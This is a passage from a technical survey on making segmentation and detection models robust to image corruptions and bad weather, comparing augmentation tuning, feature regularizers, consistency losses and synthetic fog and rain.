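$$g(\alpha) = \frac{A(0)-A(\alpha)}{A(0)-A(1)} - \frac{\mathrm{KID}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{KID}(1)} + 2\alpha$$

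$A(\alpha)$ is mIoU at strength $\alpha$. The first term is the share of the total accuracy loss that has occurred by that strength, and the second is the share of the total image change. The curve rises from 0 to 2, steeply where accuracy falls faster than the images change.

The algorithm then looks for five strengths at which $g$ equals 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2:

1. Train the model on clean images for a while.
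2. Draw a straight line from $g = 0$ at no change to $g = 2$ at maximum strength, and read off the first guesses.
3. Measure the true value of $g$ at the guess with the greatest uncertainty.
4. Fit a smooth rising curve through all the measured points and read off new guesses.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the uncertainty is small enough.
6. Train with the resulting strengths, and update them at four points during training.

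This produced strengths of 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 1 for lightening the red channel, so most training images had fairly mild changes. The strengths for darkening the whole image were almost evenly spaced, and the analysis hardly changed anything there.

During training, each of the 24 operations has a probability of 1/25, and so does leaving the image clean. Within an operation, the probability of a strength is proportional to the square of the model's mIoU at that strength. If the five scores are 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30, the mildest setting gets 36% of the draws and the strongest 7%. (A figure caption in the paper says that the harder settings get more, which contradicts the formula.)

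The table shows mIoU for PSPNet after training on Cityscapes. Some of the paper's tables swap the labels for mIoU and average pixel accuracy on ACDC, so the ACDC figures here are the lower of the two. A class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the model classifies correctly.

| Training | Clean Cityscapes | ImageNet-C corruptions | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 69.9 | 31.5 | 25.8 |
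| All operations, no sensitivity analysis | 69.7 | 31.4 | 27.1 |
| Sensitivity analysis, no geometric operations | 42.4 | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Sensitivity analysis, no color operations | 70.2 | 31.4 | 27.2 |
| Full method | 71.8 | 32.6 | 26.3 |

The 101% improvement in clean mIoU that Zheng and colleagues emphasize is relative to a very weak baseline of 35.7. Compared with the standard recipe, the full method gained 2.0 points on clean images and 1.1 on corrupted ones, even though its training operations include Gaussian noise, which is also one of the test corruptions. Sensitivity analysis slightly reduced accuracy on images of real bad weather. With SegFormer, the gain on clean images was only 0.03 points. The largest improvement came on abdominal CT scans, where mIoU under corruption rose from 31.0 to 37.1, but it fell from 12.9 to 12.1 on PASCAL VOC.

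The version without color operations did as well as the standard recipe, so geometric operations needn't harm segmentation. Because this method applies one operation at a time, the label map can move with the image. The collapse to 42.4 without geometric operations is odd, because standard segmentation recipes do well with little more than resizing, cropping, flipping and color changes. It may reflect a problem in training rather than a need for rotation and shear.

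A hyperparameter search is simpler but takes more compute, because each trial requires a training run. In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024) describe using grid search or Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. To reduce the compute needed, they suggest training a small classifier to distinguish clear images from, for example, foggy ones by their features inside the model. The search then looks for augmentation settings that produce images the classifier classifies as foggy. This requires some real foggy images, and the images it finds aren't necessarily useful for training.

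A search for robustness should also score each setting on the validation corruptions and reject any that lowers clean accuracy too much. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, a version of AutoAugment with operations selected for ordinary detection accuracy raised mPC on Cityscapes-C only from 15.4 to 15.8. A small search over three strengths and two shares of augmented images takes six runs, which is enough to find out whether the default settings are badly wrong.

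### Signs of a bad setting

Looking at about a hundred augmented images with their labels drawn on top will catch most serious mistakes before training. After that, these results suggest that something is wrong:

- Clean accuracy falls sharply while rPC hardly moves, as with PRIME on COCO. The augmentation is probably too strong, or the training too short.
- Small objects lose much more accuracy than large ones. A rise in the share of objects that the detector misses points the same way.
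- AP at strict IoU thresholds falls while AP50 holds up. The detector still finds objects but places its boxes badly, so the labels may not be moving with the pixels.
- Nearly all the gain comes from one group of corruptions. The model may have learned to cope with noise and little else.
- Accuracy rises in the target condition and drops everywhere else. In one segmentation experiment by Hammam and colleagues, rain augmentation came with a rise from 37.4 to 53.6 mIoU on rainy images and a fall from 72.8 to 64.8 on clear ones.
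- The model scores almost as well on augmented training images as on clean ones from the start. In that case the augmentation is too weak to teach it much, and a stronger setting is worth a run.

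## Regularizing features inside the network

Stylized images and corruption augmentation change the network's input. Other methods disturb the features inside the network, or add a loss term that penalizes features or predictions that change too easily. Some also need altered images, but only to compare them with the originals. Most add no computation when the finished model runs. Their gains are usually a few points at best, although small SegFormers have gained eight or nine.

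### Adding an image's average feature

Noise or fog affects a whole image in much the same way, so its effect on one channel of features should be similar at every position. Rodriguez Salgado, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers*, built a training method on this idea. It takes the features $X$ from one stage of the backbone and changes them in three steps:

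1. Average each channel $c$ over all $H \times W$ positions, which gives a short list of numbers, $x$, for the whole image.
2. Rescale this list to a fixed length $\epsilon$.
3. Add it to the features at every position.

$$x_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j,m} X_{c,j,m}, \qquad \hat X_{c,j,m} = X_{c,j,m} + \epsilon\,\frac{x_c}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

Suppose two channels have averages of 3 and 4. Treated as a vector, these averages have length 5, so with $\epsilon = 9$ the method adds $9 \times 3/5 = 5.4$ to every value in the first channel and $9 \times 4/5 = 7.2$ to every value in the second. This doesn't change the position of anything in the image, so the pixel labels stay valid. The method acts at SegFormer's four stages with a probability of 0.3, and only during training.

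| SegFormer version | Parameters (millions) | Clean Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | Gain on Cityscapes-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 3.4 | 76.3 → 76.4 | 49.2 → 57.4 | 8.2 |
| B1 | 13.1 | 78.5 → 78.2 | 52.8 → 61.7 | 8.9 |
| B2 | 24.2 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 58.3 → 66.7 | 8.4 |
| B3 | 44.0 | 80.9 → 81.5 | 60.7 → 68.2 | 7.5 |
| B4 | 60.8 | 82.6 → 82.1 | 65.4 → 69.0 | 3.6 |
| B5 | 81.4 | 82.4 → 82.2 | 66.7 → 69.3 | 2.6 |

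With this training, B2 matches an ordinary B5 on corrupted images with less than a third of the parameters, though it scores 1.2 points lower on clean ones. B5 gains much less from it, and nearly two thirds of its gain comes from snow (43.1 to 58.2) and impulse noise (55.2 to 66.6). Its JPEG score falls from 58.9 to 54.7.

Extra training can't explain the improvement. When Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues fine-tuned finished models for another 16,000 iterations, B0 reached 56.3 on Cityscapes-C with the method and 50.5 without it. For B5, the scores were 69.7 and 66.3.

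The method also helps with corruptions other than noise. On the 12 corruptions outside the noise group, an ordinary B0 averaged 54.4. Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise raised this to 56.9, and feature augmentation raised it to about 58.4. On a second test, which used corruptions chosen to be unlike the standard ones, B0 improved from 43.1 to 49.5 and B5 from 58.8 to 63.9. However, two unusual kinds of noise account for more than three quarters of B5's gain.

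The method does less well on other datasets and backbones than it does with SegFormer on Cityscapes. On ADE20K, the six SegFormers gained 0.8 to 2.6 points on corrupted images and lost 0.4 to 1.6 on clean ones. On Cityscapes, Twins-SVT, another transformer, gained 3.7 points on corrupted images but lost 2.0 on clean ones, and Swin-T gained only 1.2 on corrupted images. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues suggest that the method suits backbones with global attention better than it suits Swin, which uses small attention windows. Their explanation fits these results but rests on very few models.

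AugMix, used without its consistency loss, was much less effective than feature augmentation on B0 (52.2) and about as good on B5 (69.0). It lengthened training by 47%, compared with 2% for feature augmentation. On B5, AugMix was about 10 points better under JPEG compression and 12 better in frost, while feature augmentation was about 5 points better under defocus and glass blur. Because the two methods help with different corruptions, combining them is an obvious thing to try, but the paper has no results for the combination.

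It's less clear why the method works. Removing the averaging step eliminated the gain, which the paper takes as evidence that the disturbance has to be the same across each channel. But that version also rescales the disturbance over the whole feature map instead of at each position. On a 1024 by 1024 crop, this makes the total change in the first stage 256 times smaller, so it would be expected to have almost no effect. The comparison with random noise added evenly to each channel is more informative. That noise raised B1 from 52.8 to 56.7 on corrupted images, while the average feature raised it to 61.7.

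Results also depend on when the disturbance begins. When it began in the first iteration, B1 ended at 64.4 on clean images and 45.4 on corrupted ones. Starting it after 16,000 of the 160,000 iterations avoided this collapse.

### Spreading attention over more tokens

In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) address a weakness they observed in self-attention. In the deeper layers, nearly all tokens attended mostly to the same few tokens. Adding noise to the image could change which tokens those were, which changed the features everywhere.

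Their first remedy, token-aware average pooling, mixes each token with its neighbors before attention. A small predictor chooses how wide an area to use for each token $i$:

$$\mathrm{TAP}(X)_i = \sum_{d=0}^{K-1} w_{i,d}\;\mathrm{pool}_d(X)_i$$

Here $\mathrm{pool}_d$ averages tokens spaced $d$ positions apart, $d=0$ leaves the token unchanged, and $w_{i,d}$ are the predicted weights. They use $K=4$. Fixed pooling over 3 by 3 tokens also made a classifier more robust, but it lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points, while adaptive pooling raised it by 0.4 points.

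They also add an attention diversification loss, which penalizes tokens for attending to the same places. Let $A_i$ be the list of attention weights that token $i$ gives to all $N$ tokens. The loss ignores small weights and compares what remains with the average list, $\bar A$:

$$\hat A_i = \mathbb{1}(A_i \ge \tau/N)\,A_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\hat A_i \cdot \bar A}{\lVert \hat A_i\rVert\,\lVert \bar A\rVert}$$

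If a token spread its attention evenly, every weight would be $1/N$. With $\tau = 2$, the loss counts only weights of at least $2/N$. Comparing each list with the average avoids comparing every pair of tokens. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus this term, averaged over layers.

The next table shows the effect on FAN-B-Hybrid, a larger version of the fully attentional backbone. Lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better.

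| Version | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Clean Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 60.6 |
| With pooling | 84.3 | 44.9 | 82.7 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| With diversification loss | 84.0 | 44.4 | 82.4 | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| With both | 84.3 | 43.7 | 82.9 | 69.7 | 63.6 |

The improvement carries over from classification to segmentation. The two changes together removed about 5% of the normalized error on ImageNet-C. They closed about 7% of the gap to a perfect mIoU on Cityscapes-C and about 8% on ACDC's real bad-weather images. Accuracy on clean images also rose.

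On Cityscapes-C, combining pooling with the diversification loss scores only 0.3 points higher than using the loss alone. That difference is too small to trust from single runs, especially since Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues list the original model at 66.9 rather than 67.3. The loss alone may therefore be enough. It leaves the network unchanged, while pooling adds about 1% to the network's computation.

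The segmentation model started from an ImageNet model trained for 300 epochs with both changes, so the experiment can't show how much a developer would gain by adding them only when fine-tuning weights pretrained without them. Guo and colleagues also didn't test any detectors.

### Keeping the stable filters

Suppress and Diversify, the 2026 method of Yang and colleagues, works on the first layers of a backbone. They call the route from the image to one feature channel a pathway, $P$, and measure its sensitivity to a corruption $h$ by

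$$D = \frac{\lVert P(x) - P(h(x))\rVert}{\lVert x - h(x)\rVert}$$

which is the change in the feature divided by the change in the image. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the share of stable features shrank with depth. They then switched off half of the first layer's pathways at a time and retrained only a final classifier on clean images. Networks that kept the stable half lost less accuracy under corruption than those that kept the unstable half.

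The method uses this finding early in training:

1. After each of the first few epochs, pass a batch of clean images and altered copies through the first layers. The copies have changed contrast and added noise.
2. Score the current set of $K$ pathways for how similar their features are on the two versions, and keep the best set so far.
3. Retain the most stable half of that set. Replace the rest with altered copies of the retained filters, made by shuffling their input channels and then flipping or transposing their weights.
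4. Freeze the new set and train the rest of the network normally.

The score in the second step is

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R\bigl(P_k(x), P_k(\hat x)\bigr) + \lambda\,\sigma(n/N)$$

where $R$ measures similarity, $\hat x$ is the altered image, and $n/N$ is the share of the scoring rounds completed. The second term grows with $n$, which favors later sets because their filters have had more time to become useful. Scoring takes about a third of a second per round, against 38 minutes for an ordinary ImageNet epoch.

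Most of the benefit seems to come from replacing filters rather than selecting them. With ResNet-18, selection alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 33.5%, while the full method raised it to 34.8%. In another comparison, adding random noise to the filters' weights gave 35.3% to 35.5%, close to the 35.6% from flipping and shuffling them, so the particular transformations may matter little.

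Yang and colleagues tested the method on all three tasks, which allows a direct comparison. The last column shows the increase in the corrupted score as a percentage of its starting value.

| Task | Model | Clean | Corrupted | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 74.5 | 39.2 → 42.7 | 9 |
| COCO, AP | Faster R-CNN | 37.6 → 37.2 | 17.5 → 18.2 | 4 |
| COCO, AP | RetinaNet | 36.3 → 36.6 | 17.1 → 17.6 | 3 |
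| COCO, AP | YOLOv5s | 39.8 → 39.1 | 19.9 → 22.1 | 11 |
| COCO, AP | YOLOv8s | 46.1 → 45.0 | 25.5 → 27.0 | 6 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | DeepLabv3+ | 78.6 → 77.9 | 36.2 → 39.2 | 8 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | Mask2Former | 79.3 → 77.3 | 40.8 → 47.1 | 15 |

The eight segmentation models tested on Cityscapes had relative gains of 7% to 15%, compared with 9% for the classifier, but detectors with a pretrained ResNet-50 gained only 3% to 4%. The two YOLO models did better, possibly because developers usually train YOLO detectors from scratch, so the method can act before the first layers have settled. The paper doesn't test this explanation. YOLOv8s gained 1.5 points under corruption but lost 1.1 on clean images, which makes the method a poor choice for a camera that mostly produces clear pictures.

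The gains largely disappeared in real bad weather. On ACDC, four of six segmentation models changed by 0.3 points or less, including Mask2Former, which had gained the most on Cityscapes-C but lost 0.2 on ACDC. The other two, GCNet and PSPNet, gained 3.8 and 1.6 points. Yang and colleagues list the loss of clean accuracy as a consistent limitation.

### Consistency losses

A consistency loss penalizes a model for giving different predictions, or computing different features, for two versions of the same scene. OA-Mix, the object-aware image augmentation, comes with one that compares class predictions for the same region in the original and altered images. With $p$ and $p_+$ as the two sets of class probabilities, Lee and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

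$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}} = \tfrac12\bigl(\mathrm{KL}[p \,\Vert\, M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_+ \,\Vert\, M]\bigr), \qquad M = \tfrac12(p + p_+)$$

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. If the model gives a region a 90% probability of being a car in the original image and 50% in the altered one, with the rest on background, the loss is about 0.10. The loss is zero when the predictions agree, even if both are wrong, so training still needs the ordinary detection loss.

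One method adds a contrastive loss that pulls features of the same object class together and pushes features of different classes apart. Different background regions may contain parts of different objects, such as a car and a pedestrian, so the loss matches each background region only with its own altered version.

Adding consistency and contrast together raised the score of a Faster R-CNN trained with OA-Mix from 20.8 to 21.8 on Cityscapes-C and from 42.7 to 43.4 on clean images. OA-Mix alone had added 5.4 points under corruption. Treating all background regions as one class gave 21.1 on Cityscapes-C, so not grouping them seems useful, although the 0.7-point difference could partly be chance.

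A larger gain comes from real photographs. Gella, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherProof*, assembled pairs of clear and bad-weather images of the same scenes, with shared pixel labels. Their feature consistency loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the clear image's features, $F(J)$, and the degraded image's features, $F(I)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FCL}} = 1 - \frac{F(J)\cdot F(I)}{\lVert F(J)\rVert\,\lVert F(I)\rVert}$$

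An alternative, the output loss, compares the two predicted label maps. InternImage, trained with ordinary cross-entropy on both kinds of image, scored 45.2 mIoU in bad weather. The feature loss raised this to 48.8 and the output loss to 48.0. The feature loss worked best when introduced gradually from early in training, since the backbone is pretrained, and the output loss worked best when delayed until the new decoder gave stable predictions. However, the choice of schedule changed the results by only about half a point. Clean accuracy is reported only for a version that also includes language guidance, so the effect of the losses alone on clean accuracy is unknown.

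A 2026 contest on the same kind of data produced the opposite result. In *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried feature consistency between clean and degraded images, using both cosine similarity and KL divergence. Both consistently did worse than standard cross-entropy. The paper gives no scores, loss weights or schedule for these runs, so it is unclear how much worse they did or why.

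Another entry in that contest did use consistency successfully. Chai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge*, ignored the labels on degraded images. A slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher, labels each mildly augmented image, and the model learns to reproduce those labels on strongly augmented versions. Only pixels where the teacher's confidence reaches 95% count:

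$$\mathcal{L}_d = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{u\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl(\max_c p^w_c(u) \ge 0.95\bigr)\;\mathrm{CE}\bigl(p^s(u),\,\hat y^w(u)\bigr)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pixels, $p^w$ is the teacher's prediction, $\hat y^w$ is its most likely class, and $p^s$ is the model's prediction on a strongly augmented version of the image. The full loss averages this expression over two such versions. With a frozen DINOv2 backbone, the reported mIoU rose from 0.69 to 0.79 when training included the degraded images. The exact scores are doubtful because the paper gives the same values for Dice, which should be higher than mIoU at this level of accuracy.

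Differences in the availability of labels explain part of the disagreement. Chai and colleagues compared consistency training with a model that never saw a degraded image, so their gain includes the benefit of the extra images. Xu and colleagues trained with labels for the degraded images, so cross-entropy already trained their model toward the correct answer for both versions of a scene. Forcing the features to match as well could discard details that help in only one version.

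Labels can't be the whole explanation, because Gella and colleagues also used them and still saw a gain. They trained the extra-large InternImage, while the contest entry trained SegMAN-S, a network with about 31 million parameters, on only 513 scenes. A small model may have less capacity to satisfy both losses. The unreported loss weights and schedule are just as plausible a cause, since a consistency term that is too strong could easily hurt training. OA-Mix differs in that it compares class predictions instead of forcing features to match, and its altered images match the originals exactly except for the augmentation.

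### When to add one of these methods

Once the backbone and augmentation are fixed, a feature regularizer is useful only for the gain it adds, and few papers measure that gain. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues added Suppress and Diversify to AugMix and cut mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1. But on corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, the error rose slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4 with AugMix and from 75.5 to 75.7 with TrivialAugment. Clean accuracy fell by more than a point in both cases. Their altered images use contrast changes and noise, which are also in ImageNet-C, so part of the gain may be specific to that benchmark.

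Global average feature augmentation is worth trying on a small or medium SegFormer, even if the other training choices are settled. Fine-tuning a trained model for 16,000 iterations is enough to see whether it helps, and a good starting augmentation strength is one that clearly lowers the unmodified model's accuracy. The larger B4 and B5 models have less to gain and need a separate check on JPEG images.

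The diversification loss makes sense for a team pretraining its own transformer. Other teams would do better to start from weights already trained with the loss, if such weights exist for a suitable backbone.

Suppress and Diversify is hard to recommend for a Faster R-CNN with a pretrained ResNet-50. It gained 0.7 AP on COCO-C, whereas replacing ResNet-50 with Swin-T gained 8.0 in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. A YOLO model or a segmentation model without strong augmentation is a better candidate for the method, provided the drop in accuracy on clean images is acceptable and the gain holds over several seeds.

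Consistency losses are most promising when there are plenty of degraded images without labels. If the labels exist, the baseline is cross-entropy on both the clean and degraded versions. The consistency term should start with a low weight and be removed if accuracy on held-out scenes doesn't improve.

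## Weather augmentation and synthetic adverse images

Labeled photographs of fog, heavy rain and snow are scarce, so developers often add the weather to clear photographs, which lets them keep the existing boxes and masks. The methods range from a short fog formula to chains of simulators and image generators, and the elaborate ones don't reliably outperform the simple ones. Training on these images usually improves results in real bad weather by a few points at most, and segmentation tends to gain more than detection.

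### The fog formula

Fog scatters away some of the light coming from an object and adds pale light of its own. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard model of daytime fog to turn Cityscapes into Foggy Cityscapes:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + L\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta\,\ell(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is a pixel in the clear photograph, $I(x)$ is the same pixel in fog, $L$ is the color of the fog and $\ell(x)$ is the distance to the object in meters. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and it falls exponentially with distance. The constant $\beta$ sets the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ drops to 0.05, or $2.996/\beta$, so $\beta = 0.01$ means a visibility of about 300 meters.

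Suppose a dark car has a pixel value of 60, the road beside it 110 and the fog 200, with $\beta = 0.01$. At 50 meters, $t$ is 0.61, so the car becomes $60 \times 0.61 + 200 \times 0.39 \approx 115$ and the road 145. At 200 meters, $t$ is 0.14, so the car becomes 181 and the road 188. The contrast between car and road shrinks from 50 to 30 at the shorter distance and to 7 at the longer one.

The formula doesn't move any pixels, but it can make a labeled object invisible. With a visibility of 100 meters, a car 200 meters away differs from the road by about a tenth of a gray level, yet the detector is still trained on its box. Removing boxes well beyond the visibility distance would be a simple precaution.

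The hard part of simulating fog is getting the distances. Sakaridis and colleagues had stereo camera depth estimates with large holes and errors. They divided each photograph into small patches of similar color, fitted a flat plane to each patch with enough depth data, and gave the other patches the plane of a similar patch nearby. They then smoothed the transmission map along the edges in the photograph. A segmentation model trained on images with this fog scored 37.8 mIoU on real foggy images, compared with 36.2 for a model trained on fog made by filling the holes with the nearest depth value.

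Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, estimate depth from a single photograph. They also tried filling in the sparse measurements of a laser scanner, which was more accurate within 120 meters, with a typical error of 1.9 meters rather than 3.9. But this method placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 meters away, so the sky would stay clear while buildings in front of it disappeared. For synthetic fog, placing distant regions far away matters more than measuring nearby distances precisely. They also corrected the fog's color, since sampling it from a clear sky gives a blue tint. Real fog is nearly neutral because its droplets scatter all colors about equally.

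### Training on synthetic fog

Sakaridis and colleagues took a convolutional segmentation model trained on clear Cityscapes images and fine-tuned it on 498 foggy ones. On 101 real photographs of foggy driving, mIoU rose from 34.9 to 37.8 overall and from 52.4 to 57.4 for the ten most frequent classes. The gain depended on the learning rate schedule. With a constant rate instead of a decaying one, the fine-tuned model's overall mIoU was 34.4, slightly below the original 34.9.

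Training on light or medium fog worked about equally well (37.6 for $\beta = 0.005$ and 37.8 for 0.01), while thick fog gave 36.1. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that the real test images mostly show light or medium fog. On synthetic test images, the fine-tuned models handled fog lighter than their training fog but got worse in thicker fog. The gain from fine-tuning was largest for things more than 50 meters away, where fog degrades the image most.

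Another 20,000 images had no fine labels, so the original model labeled the clear version of each one, and those predictions served as labels for its foggy copy. Training on these foggy copies improved results further, because the model is far more reliable on the clear versions.

Training on fully rendered scenes can also help. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained on 25,000 artificial foggy street scenes and beat earlier methods on images of real fog around Zurich. Combining their images with the older, partly synthetic ones improved the results further.

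For detectors, there is less evidence of a benefit in real fog. Mohamed and Huang added fog to up to 270,000 images from the Waymo driving dataset. One training set had a fixed visibility of 150 meters, and another mixed five levels from 50 to 300 meters. For both Faster R-CNN and YOLOX-S, a small one-stage detector, training on three quarters of the mixed set gave results that weren't statistically different from training on the full fixed set. Three seeds per setting are too few to prove that the results are equal, but varying the density takes no extra effort.

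They then fine-tuned the detectors on real fog, using a dataset of 1,140 photographs split into training, validation and test images. At the default learning rate, detectors pretrained on synthetic fog performed worse than those trained only on the real images. At ten times that rate, they performed better by up to 1.2 AP. These runs used one seed and a test set of roughly 170 images, so the gain could easily be chance. The result goes against the usual advice to fine-tune with a low learning rate, perhaps because small updates also preserve biases learned from artificial fog.

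### Rain and wet roads

Rain is harder to imitate because it leaves streaks in the air and also changes how the ground looks. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, simulated falling drops and how each one catches the scene's light. Training on the rendered images improved detection by 15% and segmentation by 35% on real rainy images from nuScenes, another driving dataset. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), which adds learned image translation to the physical simulation, reports gains of 21% and 37%. These gains are relative to the original scores in rain, so they are much smaller in percentage points. Segmentation had more to regain because rendered rain had reduced its accuracy by about 60%, compared with 15% for detection.

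CascadeRS, a method that Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, also makes the ground wet. It needs a depth map and a segmentation map, both of which come from pretrained models, and has four steps:

1. Mirror the scene above the road onto the road and sidewalk, blur the reflection and blend it in.
2. Add puddles with irregular outlines, restricted to the ground, and distort the reflections inside them.
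3. Add fog according to depth, with a thin extra layer near the ground.
4. Draw rain streaks in ten depth layers, with longer and brighter streaks close to the camera.

Tijink and colleagues trained two segmentation models on Cityscapes with 30% of the images made rainy, at ten intensities from light to extreme. They tested both on real rain from ACDC and on clean Cityscapes images. Besides mIoU they report a frequency-weighted IoU,

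$$\mathrm{FWIoU} = \sum_k \frac{g_k}{n}\,\mathrm{IoU}_k$$

where $g_k$ is the number of pixels of class $k$ and $n$ is the number of labeled pixels. Road therefore counts for much more than bicycles, while mIoU counts them equally. The last two columns give the change in IoU for road and sidewalk.

| Model | Test images | mIoU | FWIoU | Road | Sidewalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | real rain | 42.6 → 42.2 | 78.2 → 80.0 | +10.5 | +13.0 |
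| SegFormer-B2 | clean | 68.1 → 67.1 | 90.3 → 90.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| GCNet | real rain | 35.5 → 39.3 | 72.4 → 78.6 | +19.4 | +23.4 |
| GCNet | clean | 71.6 → 70.3 | 91.1 → 90.8 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

Both models became much better at recognizing wet ground and lost about a point of mIoU on clean images. SegFormer-B2's small drop in mIoU on real rain is within the variation across five training runs. But its IoU fell by 13.3 points on buses and 10.8 on bicycles, which canceled its gains on other classes. Buses and bicycles are rare in the training data, so these figures are less stable. The need to find the drivable surface in rain is a good reason to use CascadeRS, but a team that cares mostly about cyclists should check the bicycle IoU first.

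Adding only streaks and fog to training images can make a model less accurate in real rain. When 9% of the training images came from an older rain dataset without wet surfaces, SegFormer-B2's mIoU in real rain dropped from 42.6 to 38.8. With the same share of CascadeRS images, mIoU stayed level. FWIoU reached 80.6, slightly higher than with 30% CascadeRS images, so a larger share of rain images doesn't seem to be better.

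Training on rainy images helped detection little. Tijink and colleagues retrained DINO Teacher, a detector with a frozen DINOv2 backbone, either with 9% rainy images or with a complete rainy copy of Cityscapes added to the originals. They didn't test the 30% mixture on detection. None of the rainy training sets consistently improved accuracy in real rain without reducing it on clean images. They attribute this to the detector's eight classes, which don't include road and sidewalk, where segmentation improved most.

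That is probably a large part of the answer, but SegFormer-B2 also gained 6.7 points on cars, a class that detectors cover too, though GCNet gained only 0.4. The frozen backbone may also matter, since it leaves only the detection layers to adapt. The artificial rain may also obscure small objects too much and large ones too little. On CascadeRS images at the highest rain intensity, the pretrained detector scored 19.9 AP, close to its 19.1 in real rain, but it scored 1.1 against 3.8 on small objects and 46.8 against 41.7 on large ones. Tijink and colleagues suggest training on heavier rain, which would make small objects even harder to see.

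### Simulators and translated photographs

A driving simulator can replay exactly the same scene in different weather, which is almost impossible with a real camera. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, used this to train an image translator:

1. Record a drive in clear weather in the CARLA simulator and replay it in fog, in rain and at night.
2. Optionally restyle the simulated images with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. This also supplies snow, which CARLA lacks.
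3. Train a translation network on the matched pairs to turn clear images into bad-weather ones. A second network learns to spot fakes, which pushes the first to make its output more realistic.
4. Apply the translator to real, labeled photographs from the clear part of ACDC.

For segmentation they used REIN, which adds adapters to a large frozen backbone. They trained it on the clear ACDC photographs plus a mixture of translated photographs, restyled simulator images and ordinary augmentation, which darkens or grays the picture and adds haze, drops or snowflakes. The model scored 78.57% mIoU on ACDC's bad-weather test images, compared with 77.6% for the published REIN.

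The two scores aren't directly comparable, because published models of this kind typically train on Cityscapes alone, while this one also trained on clear photographs from ACDC. Shapiro and colleagues also matched some of their colors to 20 unlabeled ACDC frames from each weather condition, so the method does use some bad-weather data. Their validation results are more informative, because every model in the next table started from the same clear-weather training. The scores are averages over ten runs.

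| Images added to clear ACDC | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Full synthetic mixture | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The full mixture has the best overall score of the synthetic options, but its lead over ordinary augmentation comes from clear images. Across the four bad-weather columns, ordinary augmentation averages 75.3 and the full mixture 75.2. For this model, the simulator and generators added nothing in bad weather beyond what image operations that need little compute already provided. Most of the gain from synthetic images was at night, and neither the full mixture nor ordinary augmentation helped in fog.

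Shapiro and colleagues also fine-tuned a detector with an EVA-02 backbone and averaged its scores over five runs. On bad-weather images, it scored 33.3 AP with ordinary augmentation and 33.9 with images from a translator trained without diffusion. Adding diffusion to the translator's training lowered the score to 32.8 or 32.5, depending on the generator. Training the detector on real labeled bad-weather photographs gave 39.1, more than five points above the best translator's result, so a modest budget may be better spent on labeling such photographs than on training a translator.

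Training directly on the simulator's images was worse than translating photographs. It gave 29.9 AP across all of ACDC, compared with 32.5 for ordinary augmentation. Adding copies restyled by one diffusion model reduced the score to 20.6. That model rendered wet roads well but rendered poorly the details a detector depends on, such as bicycle riders.

Training on the same weather as the test didn't always give the best results. When Shapiro and colleagues added only real fog images to the training data, the detector reached 44.6 AP in fog, compared with 51.1 when they added only rain and 51.4 when they added only snow. They don't establish why. The contents of the images may matter more than the weather, because the sets differ a lot in the number, size and type of objects. These differences also explain why the detectors scored lower on clear ACDC images than on foggy ones, so comparing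 scores across the sets doesn't show how harmful each kind of weather is.

Using unlabeled photographs of real bad weather is a compromise between generating synthetic images and labeling real ones. *WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, 2026) combines simulated data with a detector's own predictions on real bad-weather data, keeping only the reliable predictions. This improved AP by up to 13% in 3D detection, which places boxes in space rather than in the image, so the gain may differ for ordinary detectors.

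### When generated images don't match their labels

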